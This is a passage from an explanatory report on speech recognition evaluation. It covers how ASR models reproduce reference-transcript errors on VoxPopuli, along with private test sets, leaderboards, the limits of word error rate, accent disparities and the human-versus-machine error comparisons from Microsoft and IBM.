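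| Share of reference errors reproduced (%) | VoxPopuli, panel's errors | VoxPopuli, errors found by people | VoxPopuli with conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 6 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 41 | 5 | 15 |
| Granite-Speech | 21 | 42 | 20 | 12 |
| Higgs-Audio | 21 | 39 | 3 | 17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 38 | 6 | 12 |
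| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The rates are at least about twice as high for the errors that people found. This may be because the panel flags only errors that several models agree on, which are probably the clearest. The ranking of the models hardly changes.

The models can transcribe words they leave out, as the missing "Thank you" shows. On full clips where speakers thank the president, five of the six high-scoring models never included the thanks, and the sixth, Higgs-Audio, included it in 6% of cases. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the clips to the opening words, all six models included it in at least 67% of cases. Phi-4 also included it 61% of the time when asked to translate the full clip into Spanish.

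### Silenced numbers and matching spellings

In a second test, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird silenced every mention of a spoken number in a clip, plus a short margin on either side, and checked whether the models still wrote it (*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*). For a speech about the "2011 draft budget", a model wrote the year although the recording no longer contained it.

Cohere-Transcribe wrote the correct number in 27% of the VoxPopuli cases, and the best-scoring models reached 30% to 40% on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. Numbers that are easy to guess from the sentence don't explain the VoxPopuli result, because Cohere-Transcribe's rate was higher, at 36%, on the 62 of 92 numbers that were hardest to predict without the audio.

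They also measured how much the rest of the recording helped a model to find the missing number. Let r be the number as written in the reference, x the recording with that number silenced, and x₀ a completely silent recording of the same length. The measure, which they call audio lift, is

audio lift = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / number of characters in r

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the number, given the words around it. A positive value means that the remaining sound made the correct number more likely.

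Some of that help could come from the other words in the sentence, so Lebryk and colleagues had synthetic voices read the same sentences. For Cohere-Transcribe, the average lift was 1.52 on the original recordings, 1.26 with cloned voices of VoxPopuli test speakers, 0.92 with cloned voices from the new parliamentary recordings and 0.54 with a generic voice. For a four-digit year, a lift of 1.52 makes the correct number about 440 times as likely as it was with silence, while 0.54 makes it about 9 times as likely. The words are the same, so the model must be using something about the voice or the recording. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice than on the originals, so synthetic speech doesn't always lower the lift.

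The third test used pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister", while LibriSpeech contains both "anyone" and "any one". For each pair, Lebryk and colleagues measured how often a model matched the reference on each spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always uses the same spelling gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets 50% at most. Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and eight were above it for "anyone" and "any one". Some reached about 90%.

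A reader loses nothing if a transcript has "any one" instead of "anyone". A model's switching between the two spellings matters as evidence that its output depends on which test set the recording resembles. Picking the expected spelling lowers the error rate only if the scoring rules count the other spelling as an error.

### Testing the explanation with new recordings

A model that has adapted to VoxPopuli in particular should reproduce fewer reference errors on parliamentary recordings made after its training. Lebryk and colleagues collected such recordings by VoxPopuli's original procedure and found the same kinds of reference error, including missing thanks. The rate at which Cohere-Transcribe reproduced these errors fell from 30% to 12%. The rate also fell for four of the other five high-scoring models, but Phi-4's stayed at 19%.

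Of the five models with low rates on VoxPopuli, Qwen3-ASR had the same rate on the new recordings and the other four had higher rates. The two groups therefore overlap on the new recordings, at 12% to 19% and 7% to 14%. These speeches were given after the models were trained, so no model can have learned their references. The models must match those errors for other reasons, such as a general tendency to tidy up speech or mistakes by the panel. Some of the 18% to 30% on VoxPopuli may have the same causes, so those rates don't directly measure benchmark fitting.

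The experiments with added audio are stronger evidence because they use the same speech each time. Adding eight seconds of conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip cut the rate to 6% or less for five of the six high-scoring models, but barely affected Granite-Speech. Adding audio from VoxPopuli instead made no such difference, but adding it to cloned voices from the new recordings raised the rate by 4 to 10 percentage points for the same five models.

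Lebryk and colleagues also changed some models directly, by removing from one layer a pattern of internal activity that VoxPopuli audio produces. In Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, this cut the reproduction of reference errors by 82% to 92%. Word error rates on the affected clips fell by 25% to 40% when measured against the corrected reference, but rose against the original one, which the benchmark uses.

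The tests can't show how the models came to reproduce errors in the reference transcripts. Developers may have trained on the test recordings, trained on similar ones, or repeatedly chosen the model version with the best benchmark score. Overlap between training and test speakers doesn't seem to be the cause. In the public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of test speakers also appear in the training data, but the high-scoring models reproduced 22% of the reference errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. The amount of training data may matter, since most of the models that reproduced errors at high rates had trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. The study covered only open models and two public test sets, so its results may not apply to commercial systems.

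### How reproduced mistakes lower the error rate

If 3% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong and each causes one error, a transcriber who writes down exactly what the speakers said has a word error rate of about 3%. A model that reproduces 18% of the reference's mistakes avoids about 0.5 percentage points of that error (0.18 × 3), and one that reproduces 30% avoids 0.9.

This can put a machine ahead of a more accurate person. If a person mishears 1% of words and reproduces none of the reference errors, the person's word error rate is about 4%. A machine that gets 1.5% of words wrong but reproduces 30% of the reference errors has a rate of 1.5 + 2.1, or 3.6%.

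The effect is also large compared with the differences between models. By the same calculation, the five models with low rates avoid less than 0.3 points. Reference errors could therefore account for between about 0.3 and 0.8 points of the six high-scoring models' advantage, and the gap between the two groups on VoxPopuli is at least 0.7 points. Lebryk and colleagues estimate that any model with a word error rate below 3% on the original VoxPopuli must be reproducing some of its reference errors.

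### Corrected and private test sets

One remedy is to correct the reference transcript. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, did this by hand for parts of VoxPopuli and of Earnings22, a collection of company calls with investors. Its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the corrections lowered models' word error rates by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. The VoxPopuli figure is close to the 3 points the panel's count implies. Whisper large-v3, which reproduced the fewest of the panel's errors, improved by 5.1 points.

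A corrected reference transcript still depends on conventions about what to write down. Artificial Analysis kept repeated words such as "the the" and speakers' grammatical mistakes but removed broken-off words. It dropped a third collection, recordings of meetings, because correcting the transcripts would have required too many judgement calls.

Correcting a public test set doesn't stop developers from fitting their models to it, so some organisations now keep test recordings private. Artificial Analysis has 469 private recordings, totalling about 250 minutes, of people reading prompts for voice assistants and call centres. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added about 30 hours of private recordings to the Open ASR Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers see only broad averages, such as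 those for read or conversational speech, so they can't tune a model to one supplier's data.

The suppliers are DataoceanAI and Appen, the company that transcribed the test set for IBM. Hugging Face asked them not to give these recordings to clients, but a commenter pointed out that both also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. A model trained on similar recordings from the same supplier could still have an advantage, so Hugging Face leaves the private recordings out of the leaderboard's default average. The default ranking therefore still depends on public test sets. The leaderboard now also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and switches spellings.

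### Leading scores in late 2026

In late November 2026, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview had the lowest word error rate on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, at 1.7%. ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 followed at 1.9%, and systems from Microsoft and China Telecom had 2.0%. Half of each score comes from the private recordings and a quarter each from the corrected versions of VoxPopuli and Earnings22.

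The weights matter because error rates differ so much between the three sets. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led in February with a weighted error rate of 2.3%. Its error rate was 1.6% on the private recordings, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on Earnings22, so equal weights would have given it 2.5%.

Scores for the same model also change over time and between providers. Scribe v2 is now at 2.2%, and Mistral's Voxtral Small has gone from 3.0% to 2.8%. At least part of this may come from the normalisation rules, which Artificial Analysis revised in April and May to accept more ways of writing numbers, codes and compound words. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported a score of 1.7% for that system in September, but by late November its leaderboard score was 2.5%. Whisper large-v3 ranges from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on which company runs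 it.

These scores are far below the 5.1% to 5.9% that human transcribers achieved on Switchboard, but the two can't be compared. Most of the new recordings are of people reading prompts or speaking in parliament, while Switchboard consists of unscripted telephone conversations between strangers. The reference transcripts also differ, because Artificial Analysis checked and corrected its transcripts by hand.

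The scoring rules are more lenient too. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists differences its software ignores, including hesitations, British and American spellings, and alternative spellings of ambiguous names in its recordings, such as "Mateo" and "Matteo". Under NIST's rules, by contrast, Microsoft's vendor got seven errors on CallHome for writing "Bensi" instead of "Bentsy". A human baseline for the new scores would require professionals to transcribe the same recordings under the same rules, but Artificial Analysis publishes results only for software.

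## What is lost when errors are added into one number

Each step in calculating a word error rate discards information. Alignment shows that a word differs from the reference, but not whether the meaning changed. Counting the errors hides which words were wrong, adding the counts together hides the types of error, and averaging over recordings hides who was speaking and whether the errors came in clusters.

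Many researchers publish only the final number. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, informally surveyed 305 speech recognition papers from the Interspeech conferences of 2023 to 2025. Of these, 86.6% used word error rate, and 180 papers used no other metric.

### Three transcripts with the same word error rate

Suppose someone says "I did look at that" in an interview. Each of these transcripts has one error in five words, so each has a word error rate of 20%:

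| Transcript | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| yeah I did look at that | insertion of "yeah" | harmless |
| I did look that | deletion of "at" | ungrammatical, but easy to repair |
| I didn't look at that | substitution of "didn't" for "did" | reverses the meaning |

The first two are hypothetical, but Harrington and colleagues found the third in their recordings from Bradford and Leicester. The type of error doesn't show how serious it is. In another of their examples, an insertion reverses the meaning by changing the reference "I was at home" to "I was not at home".

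The alignment program only checks whether two words are spelt the same. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example of a system that writes "playing" where the speaker said "Patrick". Writing "Patricia" would have counted as one error too, although a reader could more easily guess the right name from it. Cheng and colleagues give similar examples from a 69-word shopping request that people read aloud for an archive of accents. Writing "this store" for "the store" adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate, and so does writing "plastic snack" for "plastic snake".

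Word error rate counts a word with one wrong letter as completely wrong. In Gatere (2026), *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, a recogniser for Kikuyu has a word error rate of 42.97%, but an error rate of 7.79% when the scorer compares characters and ignores spaces. Misplaced spaces can widen this gap, because they make words wrong even when every letter is correct.

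Most wrong words in ordinary conversation change the meaning. Harrington and colleagues judged each substitution in their transcripts by hand and found that 88.5% changed the original meaning. Some of those changes were small, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that". Of all substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like what the speaker had said, so a person checking the transcript could easily miss them.

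### How many mixes of errors share one rate

If a transcript has E errors in total, and E is no larger than the number of reference words, the number of possible combinations of substitutions, deletions and insertions is

(E + 1)(E + 2) / 2

Eight errors in 100 words can be divided among substitutions, deletions and insertions in 45 ways. The transcript could be missing eight words and have no other mistakes, or it could contain every word the speaker said plus eight more. An error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard's 21,000 words is about 1,240 errors, which can be divided in roughly 770,000 ways.

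These totals don't show which words are wrong. If all 8 errors in a 100-word text are substitutions, there are about 186 billion possible sets of wrong words.

The transcript's length recovers some of the lost information, because it equals N − D + I. If the reference has 100 words and a transcript with 8 errors has 96, there must be four more deletions than insertions. Only three of the 45 combinations fit: 4 substitutions and 4 deletions; 2 substitutions, 5 deletions and 1 insertion; or 6 deletions and 2 insertions.

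### Trading missing words for extra ones

Developers can partly choose the mix of errors. An older, staged recogniser compares many candidate transcripts and picks the one with the highest score. A simplified version of the score for a candidate W is

score(W) = a · log p(audio | W) + log p(W) − k · (number of words in W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely the words are as language. The developer sets a, the weight on the sound, and k, a penalty for each word in the output. A higher penalty favours shorter transcripts, which removes extra words but eventually also removes words the speaker said.

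Suppose a developer tries three penalties and gets the following invented results, in errors per 100 words:

| Penalty | Wrong | Missing | Extra | WER (%) | Total if missing words count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

A developer who wants the lowest word error rate will choose a penalty of 1. If a missing word is twice as bad for users as an extra one, a penalty of 0 is better. The mix of errors in the finished system therefore depends partly on the decision to count all errors equally.

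*Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Apple to tune these two settings for people who stutter. The researchers recorded 18 people making requests to a voice assistant and used what each speaker meant to say as the reference. The error rate was 19.29%, against 5.65% for fluent speakers. Almost all of the difference came from extra words, at 13.51% for people who stutter and 1.02% for fluent speakers. Missing words were about equally common in both groups, at 1.18% and 1.34%.

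Halving the weight on the sound lowered the error rate for people who stutter to 15.0%, and adding a penalty of 1 lowered it to 14.58%. A penalty of 2 raised it to 14.94%, perhaps because the recogniser had begun to drop words that people meant to say. With the better settings, "what is my brothers add add add address" became "what is my brothers address". The assistant also identified 85.9% of the requests of people with severe stutters, up from 78.0%, so here the lower error rate did reflect a better service. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports larger gains from the same method with a bigger group. But the settings suit a reference transcript that leaves out repetitions. A court reporter who needed every repeated word would count some of those removals as deletions.

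Newer designs show similar trade-offs. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) reports that adding a separate language model reduced substitutions and insertions but increased deletions. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) compares French recognisers and reports that a language model lowered most kinds of error but raised deletions from 4.1% to 4.3% in one design and insertions from 1.4% to 2.3% in another.

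### Two dictation systems at 8.3% and 8.2%

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, November 2026), a different paper from Cheng's with the same main title, tested 11 systems on live dictation. Two of them had nearly equal error rates but different mixes of errors. One of the researchers read out 106 scripted messages, such as emails and notes: 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The team streamed the recordings to each system at the speed of speech and scored the final text as written, so "seven" for "7" was an error.

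On the quiet recordings, the word error rate was 8.3% for a copy of Whisper that the team ran itself and 8.2% for AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro. The table breaks down these rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Errors per 100 words | Whisper | AssemblyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Missing words | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Extra words | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| WER against the script | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.8) | 8.2 (7.2 to 9.1) |
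| WER against the words spoken | 6.1 (4.9 to 7.7) | 4.8 (4.0 to 5.6) |

Whisper's rate of missed words was 0.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.1 to 2.4), and its rate of added words was 1.1 points lower (0.5 to 1.8). The evidence for the difference in missed words is weaker because the interval almost reaches zero. Both intervals account for variation between messages but not between speakers, because there was only one speaker.

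The last row uses a second reference, a transcript of what the reader actually said, which Mansoor and colleagues made because the reader sometimes repeated words or corrected a slip. Against that transcript, AssemblyAI's system is 1.3 points ahead, so some of its extra words were probably spoken but not in the script. The two systems are equal only if the goal is to produce the speaker's intended message.

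The two systems also made different kinds of substitutions. Across all the English messages, 27% of AssemblyAI's substitutions were numbers in a different format from the script, compared with 14% of Whisper's. Those numbers were correct apart from their format, and many users wouldn't need to change them. Near-misses, such as "request" for "requests", made up 23% for both systems. Names accounted for 3% of AssemblyAI's substitutions and 5% of Whisper's, and other words made up the remaining 47% and 58%.

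Equal error rates on one kind of speech didn't predict equal rates on another. On the whispered messages, Whisper had an error rate of 10.1% and AssemblyAI's system 30.5%, mostly because of missing words. That result may be particular to the reader or the messages, because on whispered recordings of 107 people reading a well-known passage, Whisper had 11.5% and AssemblyAI 8.1%. The results were more consistent for Zoom's and OpenAI's live transcription services. Their rates were 7.4% and 7.3% on the quiet messages, but 34.7% and 8.8% on the whispered ones, and 25.0% and 2.1% across the 107 whispering speakers.

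### A taxonomy of dictation failures

Mansoor and colleagues sorted the failures into four levels, using fixed rules that a program can apply. For example, a "cut-off ending" means that at least the last three words are missing.

| Level | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Wrong, missing or extra words; wrong names; long gaps; cut-off endings | AssemblyAI's system cut off the ending of 4 of the 16 whispered messages |
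| Output formatting | Wrong form of number, capital letter or punctuation; wrong writing system | Zoom's service wrote 19 of 20 Urdu clips in Latin letters |
| Language handling | One language of a two-language recording missing or translated | With only English selected, Deepgram's system lost the other language in 99 of 100 recordings |
| Before the model | Speech that the app never sends to the recogniser | A silence filter raised Whisper's error rate on whispered messages to 51.4% |

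The levels describe where a failure becomes visible, which may not be where it began. When a commercial service omits a word, it may have failed to recognise the word, or its speech detector may have discarded the sound before recognition began.

The silence filter also traded one error for another. Whisper wrote stray text for 6 of 10 clips that contained no speech, and the filter eliminated all of it. The filter slightly lowered the error rate on the quiet messages too, from 8.3% to 8.0%, but it lost almost half the words in whispered messages. A developer who tested only silence and the quiet messages would have kept it. A different filter avoided most of the trade-off, with stray text on two silent clips and an error rate of 10.7% on whispered messages.

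A system can also do badly on rare words without raising its overall error rate much. Deepgram's system got 81.4% of the words in names right, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in the scripts, so this gap added about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser. They have released their code, English recordings and transcripts, so others can check the results.

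### Averaging over recordings and speakers

An average doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a 9% error rate on an eleven-sentence message could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or a perfect transcript with one sentence missing. AssemblyAI's 30.5% error rate on whispered messages was closer to the second case. Five of the 16 messages had error rates of at least 50%, including three of at least 90%. Harrington and colleagues found one place where their recogniser had skipped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words.

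Errors can also fall mainly on certain speakers. For a test set with several groups,

overall WER = w₁ · WER₁ + w₂ · WER₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of the reference words. A small group has little effect on the total. If a group speaks 10% of the words and the overall rate is 5%, that group's own rate could be as high as 50%.

The best-known measurement of such a difference comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), though it is now mainly of historical interest because the systems are old. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most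 accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%.

If each group spoke half the words, the overall rate would be 27%, which matches neither group's error rate. If white speakers spoke 90% of the words, the overall rate would be 20.6%, and the higher rate for Black speakers would barely affect it.

The two averages also understate how often transcripts were unusable. Koenecke and colleagues found that 23% of Black speakers' clips had an error rate above 50%, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips. Error rates also varied widely within the groups. Black men averaged 41% and Black women 30%. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had a typical rate close to those of white speakers in California, and they used fewer features of African American English than Black speakers at the other two sites. The racial gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said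 identical phrases, which suggests that the recognisers had more trouble with pronunciation than with vocabulary or grammar.

Recent systems still make many more errors on some accents than on others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. These are worst cases, and typical accents had smaller gaps.

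Newer systems did not reliably narrow the gap. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those the most recent systems widened it again. Canary-Qwen had an error rate of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but it did 6.7 points worse than earlier versions of Whisper on Cantonese-accented speech and 10.1 points worse on the speech of people who speak Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues suggest that developers would notice a similar loss of accuracy on standard American English, because their usual tests always include it. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that the developers published accounted for accent diversity in any way.

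*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% for five open systems on conversational African American English. Two of them had error rates of 16% to 23% on their own benchmark but more than 55% on this speech. Conversation is harder than much benchmark speech, so dialect may not explain the whole increase. The systems are also small or old, and the best current systems probably do better.

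Separate error rates for each group can also mislead. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a dataset in which people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group. The likely cause is an uneven mix of speakers, since there is no obvious reason why that age group should be harder to understand. Cheng and colleagues found that non-native speakers' recordings were relatively easy to transcribe in their five datasets. Two of those datasets come from research on speech and language disorders, so the native speakers they were compared with may have been unusually hard to transcribe.

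Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the speaker's age, sex and type of speech, along with the recording conditions, model and dataset, explained the results for individual clips. These factors explained only 4% of the variation in word error rate, but 29% of the variation in a measure that gives less weight to wrong words that are close in meaning to the correct ones. Average word error rates may still differ greatly between groups, because rates vary so much from clip to clip that even a large group difference can explain little of the total variation.

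### When a single rate is enough

Word error rate is simple and needs only a reference transcript, as Bañeras-Roux and colleagues note. Nobody has to judge how serious each mistake is, so two laboratories scoring the same texts by the same rules will get the same number. They can also compare a new system with one from years ago if the test set and rules haven't changed.

The word error rate also tracks large improvements. Harrington and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 30% for the best systems of 2005 and about 4.4% for the best now. The test sets differ, but a change in the mix of errors couldn't account for a fall of that size. Because the total includes every type of error, a system with a total of 4.4% misses at most 4.4% of the words.

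Other measures usually improve along with word error rate. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues gave a French recogniser a second stage, in which stronger language models chose between candidate transcripts. The word error rate fell from 15.45% to 13.24%, a relative reduction of 14.3%. Eight other measures, covering spelling, grammar and meaning, fell by between 8.1% and 15.8%. The two that compare the meaning of whole passages most directly fell by only 8.1% and 9.0%, so the fall in word error rate probably overstates the benefit to readers. Some transcripts of spontaneous speech got worse.

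A single error rate is enough for a developer to check whether a major change to a recogniser has helped, or for a buyer to rule out a system that makes several times as many errors as another on the buyer's own recordings. It is much less useful when the totals are close, when a few words matter far more than the rest, or when the speakers differ from those in the test. Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity on Switchboard compared error rates of 5.8% and 5.9%. The professional transcribers could have left out far more words than the machine, or far fewer, and the two rates would be the same.

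## How human and machine errors differ

In 2016, Microsoft's recogniser and the vendor's transcribers had nearly equal error rates, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Xiong and colleagues broke both rates down by type, in errors per 100 reference words:

| | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
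| Deletions | 3.3 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Insertions | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total as published | 11.1 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The machine's totals here are 0.1 points higher than the 11.0% and 5.8% that Microsoft announced. Xiong and colleagues don't explain the difference, which turns the machine's lead on Switchboard into a tie.

On CallHome, the human transcribers left out about 1,400 words, compared with about 700 for the machine. The machine wrote the wrong word more often, about 1,400 times compared with about 900 for the transcribers. It also added twice as many words as they did, although neither added many. Switchboard shows the same pattern with smaller differences, except that the machine and the transcribers added words at equal rates.

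On CallHome, the machine wrote about 98 words for every 100 in the reference, and 8 of them were wrong or extra. The human transcribers wrote about 94, of which 5 were wrong or extra. A reader could therefore trust the words in the human transcript more, but would miss more of the conversation.

### Evidence that the errors are alike

Xiong and colleagues nevertheless described the machine's errors as "substantially the same" as the human ones, with one exception. Stolcke and Droppo reached a similar conclusion in their longer comparison.

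Some of the evidence comes from lists of the ten most common substitutions, deletions and insertions in each transcript. Short function words dominate the lists for both machine and people. The two share eight of their ten most often omitted words on CallHome and seven on Switchboard. On Switchboard, both wrote "is" for "was" nine times, and both confused "in" with "and".

The lists cover only a small part of some error types. On CallHome, the ten most common substitutions make up about 8% of all substitutions in either transcript, while the ten most common deletions make up about a third of deletions.

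Stolcke and Droppo also compared error rates speaker by speaker. The correlation between the human and machine rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would mean that the two rates rise and fall exactly together. Excluding the two people who spoke only briefly on someone else's line raises the CallHome figure to 0.80. Some speakers were evidently harder for both the people and the machine, because of their voice, their subject or the telephone line. But these correlations don't show that the people and the machine got the same words wrong or made the same kinds of error. If a speaker mumbles, one transcriber may leave words out while another guesses.

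Stolcke and Droppo's last piece of evidence is an informal version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They ran it as a game for four days in 2017 on the exhibition floor of ICASSP, a signal processing conference in New Orleans. For each utterance, a player saw the human and machine transcripts side by side with the reference transcript, and had to say which one was the human's. The game used only utterances where the human and machine transcripts differed and at least one contained an error, and it highlighted the differences.

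Players picked out the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing, even though a spelling mistake in the human transcript made a few trials easy. The players were conference visitors, most of whom knew something about speech processing. They could play as often as they liked, and Stolcke and Droppo did not record the players' identities.

The test was unlikely to reveal the differences in Microsoft's own breakdown. Players could not hear the recordings because of technical problems, so they couldn't judge which mistake was the more natural mishearing. They also saw only one utterance at a time, so they couldn't notice that one transcriber left out twice as many words over a whole set of calls. With only 353 trials, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 48% to 58%, even if every trial were independent.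 Stolcke and Droppo call the result "quite preliminary".

### Hesitations heard as backchannels

The exception both papers report is the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh". The machine's most common substitution was a backchannel ("uh-huh") where the reference has a hesitation ("uh"). It made this mistake 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, while the people made it 5 and 4 times, respectively.

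If a caller says "I thought we could, uh" but the transcript ends in "uh-huh", the caller seems to be giving up the turn instead of keeping it. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people rarely confuse the two because they need the distinction to follow a conversation, so they use pronunciation, intonation and context to tell them apart. Microsoft's recogniser had no model of the dialogue.

Xiong and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the recogniser's errors on hesitations and backchannels, because the quick transcripts of the Fisher calls label these sounds inconsistently. A recogniser that learns from inconsistent labels will reproduce some of the inconsistency.

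The lists can't show the opposite mistake, in which the machine writes "uh" for "uh-huh", because Microsoft deleted the machine's hesitations before scoring. That mistake would appear as a missing backchannel.

*ASR and Human Recognition Errors* (Mansfield, 2021), a dissertation on the same transcripts, counts the individual sounds behind these classes. The machine wrote a backchannel for a sound such as "hm" or "mm" 72 times, and the people did so six times. The 72 cases are close to the total of 74 in Microsoft's lists, so "uh" and "um" may account for few of the machine's mistakes, which raises further doubt about how serious the confusion is.

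Xiong and colleagues examined the places where people had written "hmm" for a hesitation and found that in most of them, the speaker was acknowledging the other person. Some of the machine's backchannels may therefore have been reasonable transcriptions of sounds that the scoring rules class as hesitations.

The confusion is too rare to explain the machine's higher substitution rate. It affects about 0.2% of the words in CallHome, and without it the machine would still have made over 400 more substitutions than the human transcribers.

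### IBM's recogniser and transcriber

Saon and colleagues published similar lists for IBM's recogniser and Appen's best transcriber, and the exception almost disappears in them. IBM's recogniser wrote a backchannel for a hesitation four times on Switchboard and at most six times on CallHome, where Appen's transcriber did it 11 times. The confusion was a trait of Microsoft's system. The training data can't fully explain it, because about 1,700 of IBM's nearly 2,000 hours of training speech also came from Fisher.

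IBM's lists also give reason to doubt that people generally leave out more words than machines do. The table shows how often each transcriber omitted the eight words that Microsoft's CallHome lists have in common.

| Omitted word | Microsoft's vendor | Microsoft's system | IBM's system | Appen's best transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 73 | 44 | 46 | 20 |
| and | 59 | 29 | 39 | 18 |
| it | 48 | 33 | 46 | 15 |
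| is | 47 | 25 | 32 | 14 |
| the | 45 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| a | 37 | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| oh | 31 | 17 | 26 | 10 or fewer |
| that | 30 | 17 | 19 | 10 |

The two machines omitted these words at fairly similar rates. Of the two human transcribers, Microsoft's vendor omitted them more often than either machine, and Appen's transcriber omitted them less often than either.

The order reverses for added words. The ten most common insertions on CallHome add up to 67 for Microsoft's vendor, 97 for Microsoft's system, 107 for IBM's system and 132 for Appen's transcriber. The scoring of hesitations accounts for 11 of Appen's 132. Still, a transcriber who replays a passage several times and tries to write down everything will probably omit fewer words and sometimes write one that isn't there. The vendor's many omissions seem to result more from its working conditions than from how people hear.

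Appen's transcriber also omitted "not" 13 times and added it 10 times on CallHome. If the scorer splits "didn't" into "did not", mishearing "did" as "didn't" counts as an added "not", so some errors on these short words can be serious.

### Error rates by class of word

Mansfield and colleagues rescored Microsoft's transcripts in 2021, using a different method to compare the mistakes. The human and machine totals were still close, with 3,816 human errors and 3,718 machine errors across the two collections, according to Mansfield's dissertation.

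They trained a program on hand-labelled Switchboard calls to identify each word's part of speech, and it was 96.4% accurate on calls not used in training. They used the program's labels to sort the words into function words, content words and conversational words. For each class, they divided the number of errors by the number of words of that class in the reference transcript, which gives the risk of an error each time such a word occurs.

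A paired comparison of human and machine error counts for each utterance found that, in both collections, people made significantly more deletions and the machine made significantly more substitutions. The machine also made significantly more insertions, but only on CallHome.

Errors often occur in runs, and a run can mix several types. Mansfield counted the runs in both collections together:

| Contents of the run | People | Machine |
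|---|---|---|
| Only missing words | 1,120 | 678 |
| Only wrong words | 905 | 1,219 |
| Only extra words | 209 | 239 |
| Wrong and missing words | 260 | 314 |
| Wrong and extra words | 80 | 189 |

Most of the machine's surplus of extra words comes from the last row, which covers extra words next to a misrecognised word. For example, when a speaker said "jazzercise", a kind of exercise class, the machine wrote "jazz exercise". The alignment counts this single mistake as two errors, one wrong word and one extra word.

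This helps to explain the most striking result for content words, which is that on CallHome the machine was 199% more likely than people to insert one, or about three times as likely. It was also 80% more likely to misrecognise one, which matters more for the total because insertions are rare. The machine omitted 61% fewer content words than people did, according to Mansfield, and this offset much of the difference.

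The machine had particular trouble with rare words. Mansfield identified words outside the vocabulary of a language model trained on Fisher calls. Most of these would be uncommon content words. The machine replaced 299 of them with something else, and the people replaced 110. When people substituted one word for another, they were also more likely to write an unusual word. Their substitutions included 153 words outside the model's vocabulary, compared with 66 for the machine.

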